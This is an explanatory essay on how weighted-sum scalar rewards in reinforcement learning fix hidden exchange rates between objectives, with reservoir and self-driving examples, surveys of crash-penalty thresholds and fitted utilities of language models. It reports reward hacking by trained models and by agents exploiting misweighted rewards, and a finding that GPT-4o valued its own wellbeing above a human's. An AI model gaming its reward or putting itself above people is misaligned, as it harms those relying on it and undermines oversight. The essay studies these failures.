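# Hidden trade-off weights in scalar rewards, and when new tasks or environments make them unsafe

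## Scalar rewards, weighted sums and exchange rates

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, a numerical score it receives after each step. The reward is usually a scalar, meaning a single number, but designers usually care about several objectives, such as speed and safety, or a machine's output and the wear on its parts. They combine these objectives by multiplying each one by a weight and adding the results. The weights determine how much of one objective the system can give up for a gain in another. Designers mostly choose weights because behaviour in training looks acceptable, but the same weights may allow harmful trade-offs when the environment or the task changes.

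### Reward, return and policy

Researchers call the learning system an agent. At each step the agent is in some state of its environment and takes an action; the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it acts by, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write it in the standard way:

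G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Nothing else guides it, so an outcome that the reward leaves out has no influence on what the agent learns, and an outcome with a small weight has a small one.

Designers usually choose the numbers in a scalar reward by trial and error. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a water reservoir that feeds a hydroelectric plant. The designer gives a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for the power produced in each time step, and a negative reward for each step in which farmers downstream are short of water. The designer then trains the agent, watches what it does, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues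 call this process "semi-blind" because the designer tries only a few weightings and stops at an acceptable one, so the resulting policy may be far from the best available. They cite work on controlling a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. An initial study combined the two aims in a scalar reward and got acceptable results, but a later study compared several ways of valuing them and found better policies.

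### The weighted sum and its exchange rate

With two objectives, f₁ and f₂, the weighted sum is

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

In the reservoir example, without the farmers and with invented numbers, let f₁ be the units of energy the plant produces in a day, and let f₂ be −1 on a day with a flood and 0 otherwise. If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 10, a flood day lowers the reward by 10, and ten extra units of energy offset that loss. The exchange rate is therefore ten units of energy per flood day. A policy that gains eleven extra units from one extra flood day earns a higher reward than a policy that avoids the flood. In general, two changes Δf₁ and Δf₂ cancel out when w₁Δf₁ + w₂Δf₂ = 0, so offsetting a loss of one unit of f₂ takes a gain of w₂/w₁ units of f₁.

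Only the ratio between the weights matters. Weights of 7 and 70 would produce the same policy as weights of 1 and 10, because every policy's return would be seven times as large and their ranking would not change. A weight therefore means little on its own. It also depends on the units. If the designer measures energy in units a thousand times smaller, the weight on energy must also be a thousand times smaller to keep the same exchange rate.

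The same exchange rate applies to whole policies. Rewards can be summed over time and over objectives in either order, so a policy's return is the weighted sum of its separate returns in energy and floods. This is why, as *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, ordinary single-objective algorithms can handle a weighted sum once the designer has combined the rewards. It also means that the ten units of energy that offset the penalty for a flood can be spread over other days. Without discounting, an extra half unit on each of twenty days without floods is enough.

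The exchange rate is also constant, so the twentieth day of flooding lowers this reward by exactly as much as the first, though few people living by the lake would weigh the two days equally. Animals don't seem to use fixed rates either. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) grant that a region of the brain may represent something like a common currency for different goods, but point out that its "exchange" rate with particular drives varies with context. For example, an animal values food more when it is hungry and drink more when it is thirsty.

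Hayes and colleagues warn that the relation between weights and outcomes can be far from proportional, so doubling the weight on power may not double the power. A simulated control task in *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) gives an extreme case. The agent received penalties for time spent, for accelerating backward and for accelerating forward, and the experimenters tried six weightings. In the three that put no weight on time, the agent learned to do nothing, since doing nothing incurred no penalty on the objectives that still had weight.

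### The Pareto front

A vector reward keeps a separate number for each objective instead of adding them up into a scalar. A policy for the reservoir then has two returns, one for energy and one for floods, and we may not be able to say which of two policies is better without knowing what people want. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates make up the Pareto front, where improving one objective means worsening another. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses the same definition for trucks that have to trade safety against time and energy.

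We can chart one season at the reservoir with energy increasing to the right and flood days increasing downward, so the best outcomes lie toward the upper right. Four policies are available. The table lists each policy's position on the chart and its return under three weights on floods, with the weight on energy fixed at 1 and no discounting.

| Policy | Energy | Flood days | Return, w₂ = 2 | Return, w₂ = 10 | Return, w₂ = 40 |
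|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low lake | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | **60** |
| Middling lake | 90 | 1 | 88 | **80** | 50 |
| High lake | 100 | 4 | **92** | 60 | −60 |
| Careless operation | 80 | 3 | 74 | 50 | −40 |

Careless operation is off the front because the middling lake gives more energy and fewer floods. The other three policies are on the front, and each choice of weights picks out one of them, except for occasional ties. On the chart, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. The policy that training aims for is the last achievable point the line touches as it slides toward the upper right. *Multi-objective least-squares*, Stanford lecture slides by Boyd and Lall, uses the same construction for two quantities to be kept small. Its line is J₁ + µJ₂ = α, and varying the relative weight µ traces the whole trade-off curve.

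A classical theorem guarantees that the chosen point lies on the Pareto front as long as every weight is above zero. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) credits it to a 1999 book by Miettinen. If another policy did at least as well on every objective and better on one, its weighted sum would be higher, so the chosen policy could not have had the highest sum. The theorem doesn't show that the trade-off is a good one, since the high lake, with its four days of flooding, is as Pareto-optimal as the low one.

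The table also shows that an agent's behaviour only loosely constrains a weight. The middling lake gets the highest reward for any w₂ between 3⅓ and 30. A designer who sees the agent keep the lake at that level and is happy with the result therefore learns only that the exchange rate lies within this ninefold range.

Vamplew and colleagues say that no choice of weights can reach the parts of the front that curve inward. De Weck and Willcox teach the same in an MIT lecture and add that trying more finely spaced weights does not help. Suppose the middling lake were not available, and the only compromise between the low and the high lake gave 75 units of energy and 2 flood days. Nothing dominates that compromise, but it scores higher than the low lake only if w₂ is below 7.5, and higher than the high lake only if w₂ is above 12.5, so no weight selects it. However, *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective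 Reinforcement Learning* reports that the achievable set has no such inward curves in discounted problems with policies that stay the same over time.

The two claims are compatible because they differ on whether the agent may randomise. An operator who tosses a coin each season to choose between the low and the high lake averages 80 units and 2 flood days, which fills the hollow and beats the compromise. Whether this is a fair substitute depends on whether people care about the average or about each season. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a daily journey, where a traveller may want time and cost to balance out over months or on every trip. The distinction matters little for the safety worry, because a weighting can fail people badly even when it selects a point that weights can easily reach.

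True utility is what the people responsible actually want, as opposed to the reward somebody wrote down for them. Which of the three policies on the front is best depends on the town, the farmers and whoever answers to them, so it can't be determined from the table alone. Hayes and colleagues object that with scalar rewards, engineers end up making this decision, because to choose weights they have to guess both the preferences of, say, a government and the behaviour the weights will produce.

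### What can change after training

Suppose the designer has settled on w₂ = 10 and everyone is happy with the middling lake. Several quite different things might then happen.

Heavier rain could fill the lake faster, so that the same gate setting leads to a different water level the next day. This is a change in the environment's dynamics. Or the agent might take over a lake that is already full, which is a change in the starting state. Both are distribution shifts, differences between the situations the agent saw in training and those it faces in use. They move the points on the chart but don't change the slope of the line.

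Wibowo and colleagues define a shift more strictly, as a change in the process that generates a single step of interaction. The change must affect at least one of five things: the starting state, what the agent observes, how the policy runs on its hardware, the dynamics, or the reward. In their example, an obstacle moves one cell at every step. The agent sees something new each time, but a shift occurs only when the rule itself changes, say to two cells or to random moves. They also distinguish changes between training and deployment from changes that happen while the agent is operating. They draw these distinctions because a method that handles one kind of shift may fail under another, and in their comparisons no method performed best under all of them. A change in the reward falls outside the problem of hidden weights, which assumes that the reward formula stays the same.

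The task might change instead. Somebody could reuse the reward that worked for a power reservoir on one that mainly protects a city from floods, or have the trained agent run that second reservoir directly. This is task transfer, which means using a reward, or a system trained on it, for a task other than the one it was designed for. The formula still has the same terms for energy and flood days, but a flood day may cause much more damage in the new place.

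People's preferences might also change. After a bad spring, the town may decide that it cares more about floods, although the river and the job are the same. Hayes and colleagues distinguish this from a change in dynamics and give it as a reason to train a range of policies in advance, so that operators can switch between them without retraining. The argument about hidden weights does not rely on such a shift, because it holds that a change of environment or task can make the weights wrong even if preferences stay the same. In practice the distinction is a bit blurred, since people who have never faced a month-long flood may not have formed a view on how much avoiding one matters until it happens.

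### The dispute over scalar reward

The argument over scalar rewards grew out of a broader disagreement about intelligence. *Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a scalar reward. The paper saw no difficulty in having several objectives, because a single number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". It treated methods built specially for multiple objectives as solutions to special cases, which it said do not usually generalise.

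Vamplew and eleven co-authors replied that scalar reward is not enough. They argued that vector rewards are more general, because a scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods for vector rewards also cover the scalar case but not the reverse. They also argued that an agent that has only observed one combined number has no basis for adapting when its goals change. Separately, they argued that building general AI on a scalar reward carries an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

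## The argument, premise by premise

The worry about hidden weights applies to a reward that already contains the right objectives and has produced good behaviour. The argument has five premises.

1. A scalar reward that mixes several objectives fixes an exchange rate between them.
2. The designer kept that rate because the agent behaved acceptably in training.
3. Many different rates would have produced the same behaviour in training.
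4. New conditions offer trades that training did not.
5. A capable optimiser takes every trade that the rate favours.

Conclusion: under new conditions, the agent may take trades that harm the people who rely on it.

A trade is harmful here if it raises the reward but lowers true utility. At the reservoir, with a weight of 1 on energy, w₂ is the number of extra units of energy that offset one flood day in the reward. Suppose the town also has a constant exchange rate, w*. Accepting one more flood day for e extra units raises the reward if e is above w₂, and the town would refuse the trade if e is below w*, so the harmful trades are those with w₂ < e < w*. If the designer set w₂ at 10 and the town's w* is 25, a trade for 15 units is harmful, although both values would have led to the middling lake in training. A designer can also set w₂ above w*. The agent then passes up energy that the town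 would have accepted a flood day for, which is mostly just wasteful, unless somebody badly needs the power.

Only premise 1 is purely a matter of logic. Premises 2 and 4 are empirical claims about how designers work and what a deployed agent runs into. Premises 3 and 5 each combine simple mathematics with an empirical question. For premise 3, the question is how wide the range of rates is, and for premise 5, it is how closely trained systems resemble perfect optimisers.

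### The rate and how designers choose it

In a 2023 summary of their case, Vamplew and colleagues write that a scalar reward "encodes a single, fixed weighting of objectives". For a weighted sum this is just arithmetic. Other scalar rewards need a small refinement. If r is any smooth function of f₁ and f₂, the exchange rate at a given point is

(∂r/∂f₂) / (∂r/∂f₁)

and it can differ from point to point, so a designer could make the twentieth flood day cost more than the first. The formula still settles every rate in advance, and it ranks outcomes nobody thought about just as definitely as those the designer had in mind. One kind of preference has no exchange rate at all. In a lexicographic ordering, no amount of a lesser objective makes up for any loss of a greater one, and Vamplew and colleagues point out that a scalar cannot represent this.

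There is good evidence for premise 2. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose authors described their reward design process. All eight had written a linear reward, then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the system learned a satisfying policy. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward. Automation doesn't seem to have changed this much. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes the reward as code, trains an agent on it and revises the code. Most of these rewards are also weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients.

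Premise 2 also does not specify who found the behaviour acceptable. In *A Brief Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) repeat their objection that this person is often an engineer guessing at other people's preferences. Vamplew and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which must balance travel time and energy against expected harm to occupants, other people, animals and property. Most of the engineers are not ethicists or legal experts, and they may not be responsible for the car once it is on the road. So the rate may be wrong for the public even in conditions the engineers tested.

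Not every weight comes from trial and error. In wind farms, a weighted sum often combines power output with the mechanical load on the turbines, and Hayes and colleagues say that operators set its parameters from expertise. Such weights have some support beyond the behaviour they produced, so premise 2 applies less well to them. But Hayes and colleagues also describe the link between control actions, loads and future costs as an open problem, so the operators are partly guessing too.

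### What training leaves open

The middling lake won over a ninefold range of weights because the agent had only a few policies to choose from. On a smoothly curved front, every change of weight moves the best policy slightly, so a perfect measurement of the agent's behaviour would in principle recover the rate. But a designer who is merely satisfied with the behaviour hasn't measured it that precisely and would probably have accepted a range of policies along the front.

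How wide the range is depends on the task. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tests simulated arm movements with rewards that could include the distance to a target, a bonus for success and an effort cost. Without the effort cost, varying the distance weight over three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. In a task where the arm had to track a target, any bonus weight between 0.125 and 1 gave good performance and plausible movement. The paper presents this as useful to designers, who don't have to find one exact set of weights. But it is a problem for safety, because behaviour that a thousandfold range of weights can produce is very weak evidence for any one of them. Too large a weight on effort, however, made the arm fail at the task. This makes sense because distance and bonus both favour reaching the target while effort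 counts against moving at all, and designers can learn most about a weight from training when the objectives conflict.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give an exact condition for when this kind of ambiguity matters. They study systems that infer a reward from data, such as demonstrations by an expert, and show that several rewards can fit the data equally well even if the data are unlimited. Let f(R) be what a reward R leads us to observe, and let g(R) be what we want to compute from it. The ambiguity is harmless if

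f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all rewards R₁ and R₂. To apply this to weights, let f give the best policy in the training environment and g the best policy in the new one. Premise 3 is then the claim that many exchange rates share the same f, and for the argument to go through, the new trades in premise 4 must give some of those rates a different g. If they don't, the designer can stay ignorant of the right rate at no cost.

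### The parrot in the factory

Premise 4 comes most directly from Vamplew and colleagues. They expect a deployed system to meet situations that nobody foresaw in training, where the trade-offs between its objectives are unlike any it has encountered. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The system correctly identifies it as an animal but has never had to choose between animal safety, human safety, damage to products and production. If it cannot reach a responsible human, it might try to shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there is no time for that, so the system has to take drastic action at once, and people can only review it afterwards.

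The parrot is an extreme case of premise 3. If no animal ever entered the factory during training, the weight on animal safety had no effect on behaviour, so any positive weight would have seemed acceptable. Heavier rain at the reservoir is a milder case, because the agent has already traded energy against floods and the rain changes only the terms of that trade-off.

Vamplew and colleagues use this example to argue that a system that keeps its objectives separate could detect its own uncertainty and defer to people. Any agent can face unforeseen trade-offs, whatever its reward looks like, but a fixed weighted sum already determines how to resolve them. If animal safety has a weight, the sum ranks stopping the line against losing the bird, using a number that no training run tested.

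The example is a thought experiment, so it shows that new trades are possible but not how often they occur. Premise 4 could easily be false for a particular system. A factory that keeps birds out will not face this choice, and an environment can change a lot without ever offering a trade where the designer's weights and the public's lead to different choices.

### Which trades an optimiser takes

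Premise 5 is true by definition for a perfect optimiser. If the agent passed up a favourable trade, another policy would have a higher return, so the agent would not be optimal. Whether real systems behave this way is an empirical question.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings (traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game) and scored them on the reward they treated as true. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. But only four of the nine flaws were wrong weights, and in the overall tally only one of those four, too small a penalty on lane changes, lowered the true reward. With another, too little weight on smooth movement in the Atari game, the true reward did eventually fall, though only after rising earlier in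 training. Capable agents therefore seem to find the bad trade-offs that a wrong weight permits, but wrong weights quite often permit few of them.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) trained small language models with one reward for correct answers and another for giving a negative number as the final answer. For the smaller of two models, every tested weight on the second reward eventually led to almost 100% negative answers, and the score for correctness fell to 0.02–0.03, compared with 0.31 when training on correctness alone. Lowering the weight sometimes delayed the collapse but did not reliably prevent it. Training seems to have favoured the reward that was easier to earn, since a model can always produce a negative number but can solve only some of the problems. This means that we can't always predict behaviour from the weights alone, which adds to their risk.

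Premise 5 is also more plausible when the agent plans or keeps learning in the new conditions, or when somebody trains a new agent there with the old formula. A policy that stopped learning at the end of training doesn't work out the best response to a new river, and may keep acting as it did before.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

The weakest version of the conclusion is that such harm can happen. One example, with a single environment, reward and offer in the gap, is enough to establish this, and I think few people would dispute it.

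 It is compatible with the harm being very rare.

A stronger version of the argument is that the harm is a common risk of ordinary practice. For this to be true, designers must usually pick weights by trial and error, the range of rates that pass must often be wide, and deployment must often offer trades that fall in the gap. The surveys support the claim about trial and error. Booth and colleagues also ran a study in which 30 experts designed rewards for a small grid world, where an agent had to keep itself fed but could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward departed significantly from what the expert intended. The experts tended to score how good each situation looked, whereas the algorithm adds the scores up over time. So experts often get the relative sizes of rewards wrong even in a very simple task. But the environment didn't change,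 so the study doesn't measure how often a rate that worked in training fails later.

The strongest version is that scalar rewards are unsafe as such. Vamplew and colleagues come close to this when they call the risk of building general AI on scalar rewards unacceptable. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley summarised the case online in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. When a sceptical commenter asked what splitting the reward into several channels would add beyond the obvious, one of the three replied that a multi-objective approach is essential "for there to be any chance" of aligning a general AI built by reinforcement learning. In a later paper, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues say only that scalar rewards "may be problematic" when values or stakeholders conflict.

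The five premises do not establish this strongest version, because they allow for a scalar reward whose trade-off rate the right people chose and then checked against the trade-offs the system will face. Ruling out such a reward requires a further premise, either that nobody can specify such a rate or that no scalar can express what people want. Vamplew and colleagues argue for both, but neither follows just because training does not determine the rate.

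*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, attributes the problem to adding the terms together. Each term in a linear sum contributes to the reward independently, so a model can always collect some mix of points for good-looking behaviour without a correct answer, and changing the weights only moves the exploit elsewhere. In one case the reward stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. This is a reason to distrust weighted sums, but the paper's proposed remedy is a reward with a different form, which can still be a single number.

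### Four other failures

Pan and colleagues call it misweighting when a reward covers the same things as the true one but gets their relative importance wrong. The hidden-weight failure is a misweighting that training did not expose. The following problems are different, though they can also make an agent do damage after it behaved well in training.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives a hypothetical example of a reward that omits an objective. A robot's designer specified rewards for types of terrain but never considered lava. When the robot meets lava, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless result, the reward takes an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive in. Adjusting the weights on the known terrains would not help, because none of them represents lava. In the hidden-weight case, the formula does include the objective that suffers, but gives it the wrong weight.

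**A measurement can stop tracking its target.** HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, has rewards for walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that scripted policies scored highly on these rewards by hopping while facing backward or by rocking in place. The problem is what the rewards measure, and giving a faulty measure more weight would encourage more of the same behavior.

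A policy can fail to pursue a correct reward in new states. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse that is rewarded for reaching cheese. In training the cheese is usually in the top-left corner of the maze, so the mouse can learn to head for the corner and keep doing so when the cheese is elsewhere. To distinguish this failure from one caused by a bad exchange rate in the reward, we can score the agent's new behaviour with the original reward. The mouse scores badly, while an agent that exploits a bad exchange rate scores well.

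The remedies differ too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues train the mouse on mazes chosen to maximise its regret, the shortfall between its return and the best possible one. This selects mazes where going to the corner is wrong. They assume the reward is reliable in those mazes. If its weights were wrong, the same training would make the agent better at the harmful trade-off, though it might also reveal the problem to the designer before deployment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an agent can suffer from both failures at once, with goals that are badly specified and badly generalised.

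Because people change their minds, a weight that matched public opinion on climate change when training ended could be out of date a few years later. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point to how quickly attitudes have shifted on climate change, animal rights and public health. To distinguish such a shift from a hidden error, we can ask whether people would have accepted the new trade on the day training ended. If they would have refused it, the weight was already wrong.

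## Where exchange rates hide, and how to read them out

It might seem that anyone who has the formula for a weighted sum also has its exchange rates. Published rewards for self-driving cars show why this often fails. The researchers who introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, trained agents on this reward:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage. Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement and the other lane. We can't tell whether 0.00002 is a small weight until we know the scale of the damage. According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, damage runs from 0 to 1. A crash that does the greatest possible damage therefore lowers the reward by 0.00002, enough to cancel a fiftieth of a millimetre of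 progress. If damage ran from 0 to a million, the same crash would cancel twenty metres.

### Units, time steps and frequency

How much a term adds to the return depends on its weight, its size and the number of steps in which it applies, but a printed formula may give only the weight. CIRL, a method for learning to drive from camera images, rewards the car's speed in km/h at every step and subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so a car driving at 60 km/h gains 600 per second, and a sixth of a second of driving offsets the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. If each step lasted a full second, the penalty would cancel out ten times as much driving.

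Rare events can matter much less than their weights suggest. A reward for highway driving in the same survey gives 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle and up to 1 per step for speed. Knox and colleagues assume 17 overtakes per kilometre and 30 steps per second. On those assumptions, a kilometre at 80 km/h earns 1,350 for speed and 8.5 for overtaking. They had to guess the number of steps per second because the driving paper's first author did not know it. Of the ten papers they studied most closely, only one thoroughly described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end a run.

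The effect of the discount factor also depends on the length of a step. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash one minute ahead counts for about 0.2% of its stated penalty. With two-second steps, which another of the ten papers used, it counts for 74%.

Designers can normalise reward terms, usually by dividing each by its largest value, to make the weights easier to compare. But this moves part of the exchange rate into the divisor. If a designer divides speed by 40 km/h and later raises the divisor to 80 for faster roads, each extra km/h is worth half as much as before, even though the weight on speed hasn't changed.

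### Episodes, overlaps and omissions

An episode is one run of the task, from the start until the simulator resets it. When a crash ends the episode, the agent loses any later rewards but also avoids any later penalties. In a reward for driving through a roundabout, the car loses 0.1 at every step and 10 for a crash, with ten steps per second. Standing still for ten seconds therefore loses as much reward as crashing. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that when an obstacle blocks the road, a human driver waits, but an agent may hit the obstacle because a long wait loses more reward than the collision. So the exchange rate between waiting and crashing depends partly on how long the simulator lets the car wait.

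Two terms can also penalize the same thing. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both include damage to the car, so neither weight alone gives the total penalty for a dented bumper. The designer can't just delete one, because the collision penalty also covers harm to other people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear.

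When two reward terms discourage the same behaviour, it can be hard to tell which one produced the good behaviour. CIRL's reward subtracts 100 for every step in which the car overlaps the opposite lane. One second there adds up to a penalty of 1,000, ten times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. A designer who sees the car avoiding oncoming traffic might conclude that the collision penalty is large enough, when the lane penalty accounts for most of the avoidance. If a pedestrian steps into the car's own lane, only the smaller collision penalty applies.

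Leaving a term out gives it a weight of zero. The 2024 review lists nine publications that left out passenger comfort and finds that driving rewards consistently overlook economic aspects such as fuel use. A single term can also cover outcomes that people would want to weight separately. If all collisions carry one fixed penalty, a low-speed scrape is penalized as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

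### Rewards without explicit weights

Some rewards have no weights to inspect. Developers of language models often collect ratings in which people compare two answers to the same question, and then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters prefer. A common choice is to fit scores r so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward model gives each answer a single score, and nobody specifies how much accuracy or politeness should count. But if a polite answer with one mistake scores the same as a blunt answer with none, the scores imply an exchange rate in which the added politeness makes up for one mistake. Raters may never have compared such a pair, in which case the rate comes from how the model generalised from other comparisons.

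The judgements may also come from another language model. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out that developers construct scalar rewards from such judgements. It tests whether one stable utility, measured in dollars, can reproduce language models' average numerical judgements, and finds that it cannot. A scalar reward fitted to inconsistent judgements still assigns a definite rate to every trade, so the fitting procedure has to resolve the inconsistencies, and the result may match none of the original judgements.

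### The indifference-point method

Knox and colleagues propose a way to read out a rate without interpreting the weights. It needs only the total reward, G, of three complete runs, so it also works for a reward model that can score whole runs. The first run is a safe default that the agent can always choose. The other two are the good and bad outcomes of a gamble. For a car, the three runs are staying parked, reaching the destination, and driving well until a crash halfway there.

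The first step is to calculate the three returns and check their order. If the crash scores higher than staying parked, the reward favours driving however often the car crashes, and there is no indifference point. If the order is crash, parked, success, the next step is to find the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

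The last step turns p into a distance. For every crash at this point, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, and the crashed trip itself covers half the route, so

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose a reward pays 10 per kilometre and subtracts 100 for a crash, and the trip is 10 km long. A successful trip returns 100 and a parked car 0. A car that crashes halfway has already earned 50, so its return is −50. If p is the probability of a successful trip, driving and parking have the same expected return when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 1/3, or one successful trip for every two crashes. For each crash, the car therefore drives an average of 5 km on successful trips and 5 km before crashing, or 10 km in total. A car that crashes slightly less often than once every 10 km scores better than a parked one, even though the crash penalty equals the reward for an entire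 trip.

If the crashed trip returned −1,000,000 instead, p/(1 − p) would be 10,000 and the threshold about 100,000 km per collision. Rearranging the first equation shows why:

p/(1 − p) = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(idle))

The right-hand side is the loss from a crash divided by the gain from a successful trip. It is the exchange rate between the two, with step lengths, overlapping terms and time limits already included.

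Someone still has to decide what the threshold should be. Knox and colleagues compare it with the crash rates of human drivers. They also suggest expressing every term in money, which would at least make the exchange rates easy to discuss. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If we assume, for illustration, that a successful trip is worth $20 in total to everyone it affects, one death would offset the value of 580,000 trips.

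### What the survey found

Knox and colleagues applied the method to rewards from papers published before 2021. Nine contained enough information to compare the three runs, and seven of those scored the crash above staying parked. The table gives three of the seven, followed by the two that passed this test. LeTS-Drive trains a car to drive through crowds, and the last reward is for crossing intersections where the car may not see all the traffic.

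| Reward | Crash | Parked | Success | Km per collision at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | None |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 |
| Intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |

(The survey prints −515.71 as LeTS-Drive's crash return, but its own formula gives about −2,342, which also matches its published p of 0.96.)

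Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the survey's estimate for a drunk 16–17-year-old driver in the United States and still score as well as a parked car. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it. Designers had already tuned most of the nine by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

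The thresholds are approximate because Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and route lengths, and they left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. For example, the intersection reward's threshold of 0.11 km is based on a time limit of 20 seconds. If only the time limit changes, to the 60 seconds that the same paper used when something blocked the car's view, the parked car's return falls to −3 and the threshold drops to about 0.05 km. But errors of this size don't affect the main finding, since the strictest reward would have to be off by a factor of 2,000 to match even the drunk teenage driver.

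Designers have a practical reason to use small crash penalties. Early in training the car crashes constantly, so under a severe penalty it may learn that the best policy is never to move. Lowering the penalty fixes this and can look like routine tuning. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. The small penalty is then used only early in training, and the final reward still has the exchange rate people want.

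The thresholds show how bad a gamble the reward would still favour if safer ways of driving became unavailable. The survey doesn't show that the trained cars crashed as often as their rewards would allow. Even if the crash penalty is tiny, a car may avoid crashes because they end the episode and cut off future reward.

### What newer driving rewards change

The 2024 review found that most of the rewards it covered still simply added their terms, and others used hand-tuned weights. It also found no automatic framework for validating a reward, only the manual checks Knox and colleagues proposed.

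Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, try to fix several of these problems. They scale their objectives to a common range and rank them in priority levels. Level i has weight β^(i−1), with β below 1, so lower priorities count for less. Their reward also penalises getting dangerously close to other vehicles, whereas many earlier rewards penalised only crashes. They removed the penalty for running out of time, so the car has less reason to hit an obstacle instead of waiting. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, this reward reduced collision rates by 21% on average compared with baseline rewards.

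The levels still lead to a weighted sum. Progress and driving risk are both on the first level, with the same weight, because the team worried that a car with too little weight on progress would stay parked. The rewards for ending an episode set a second exchange rate. Success earns up to 1, and a collision subtracts 0.5 plus half the ratio of the car's speed to its top speed. The team multiplied both by a single empirically tuned weight, which cancels out of the equation for p. If we count only these final rewards and give a parked car 0, a crash at top speed has an indifference point of p = 1/2, or one crash for every successful trip.

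The full reward would give a different figure, because it also includes progress and risk along the way. The drop in collisions probably comes more from the risk penalty than from a large crash penalty. If so, it depends on how well the risk penalty reflects danger in new kinds of traffic. The 2026 work on heavy-duty trucks mentioned earlier instead makes the preference between objectives an input to the policy, so at least one exchange rate is explicit.

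### Exchange rates in language models' choices

Some researchers have tried to infer exchange rates from what a trained language model chooses. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took 500 descriptions of possible outcomes and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to choose one, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that

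P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fit improved with the size of the model, which suggests that larger models' choices are more consistent with each other.

The team varied the quantity of each good, such as the number of lives saved in a given country, and fitted the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b. They then calculated exchange rates by finding the quantities of two goods that had equal utility. By this measure, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the model's own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American.

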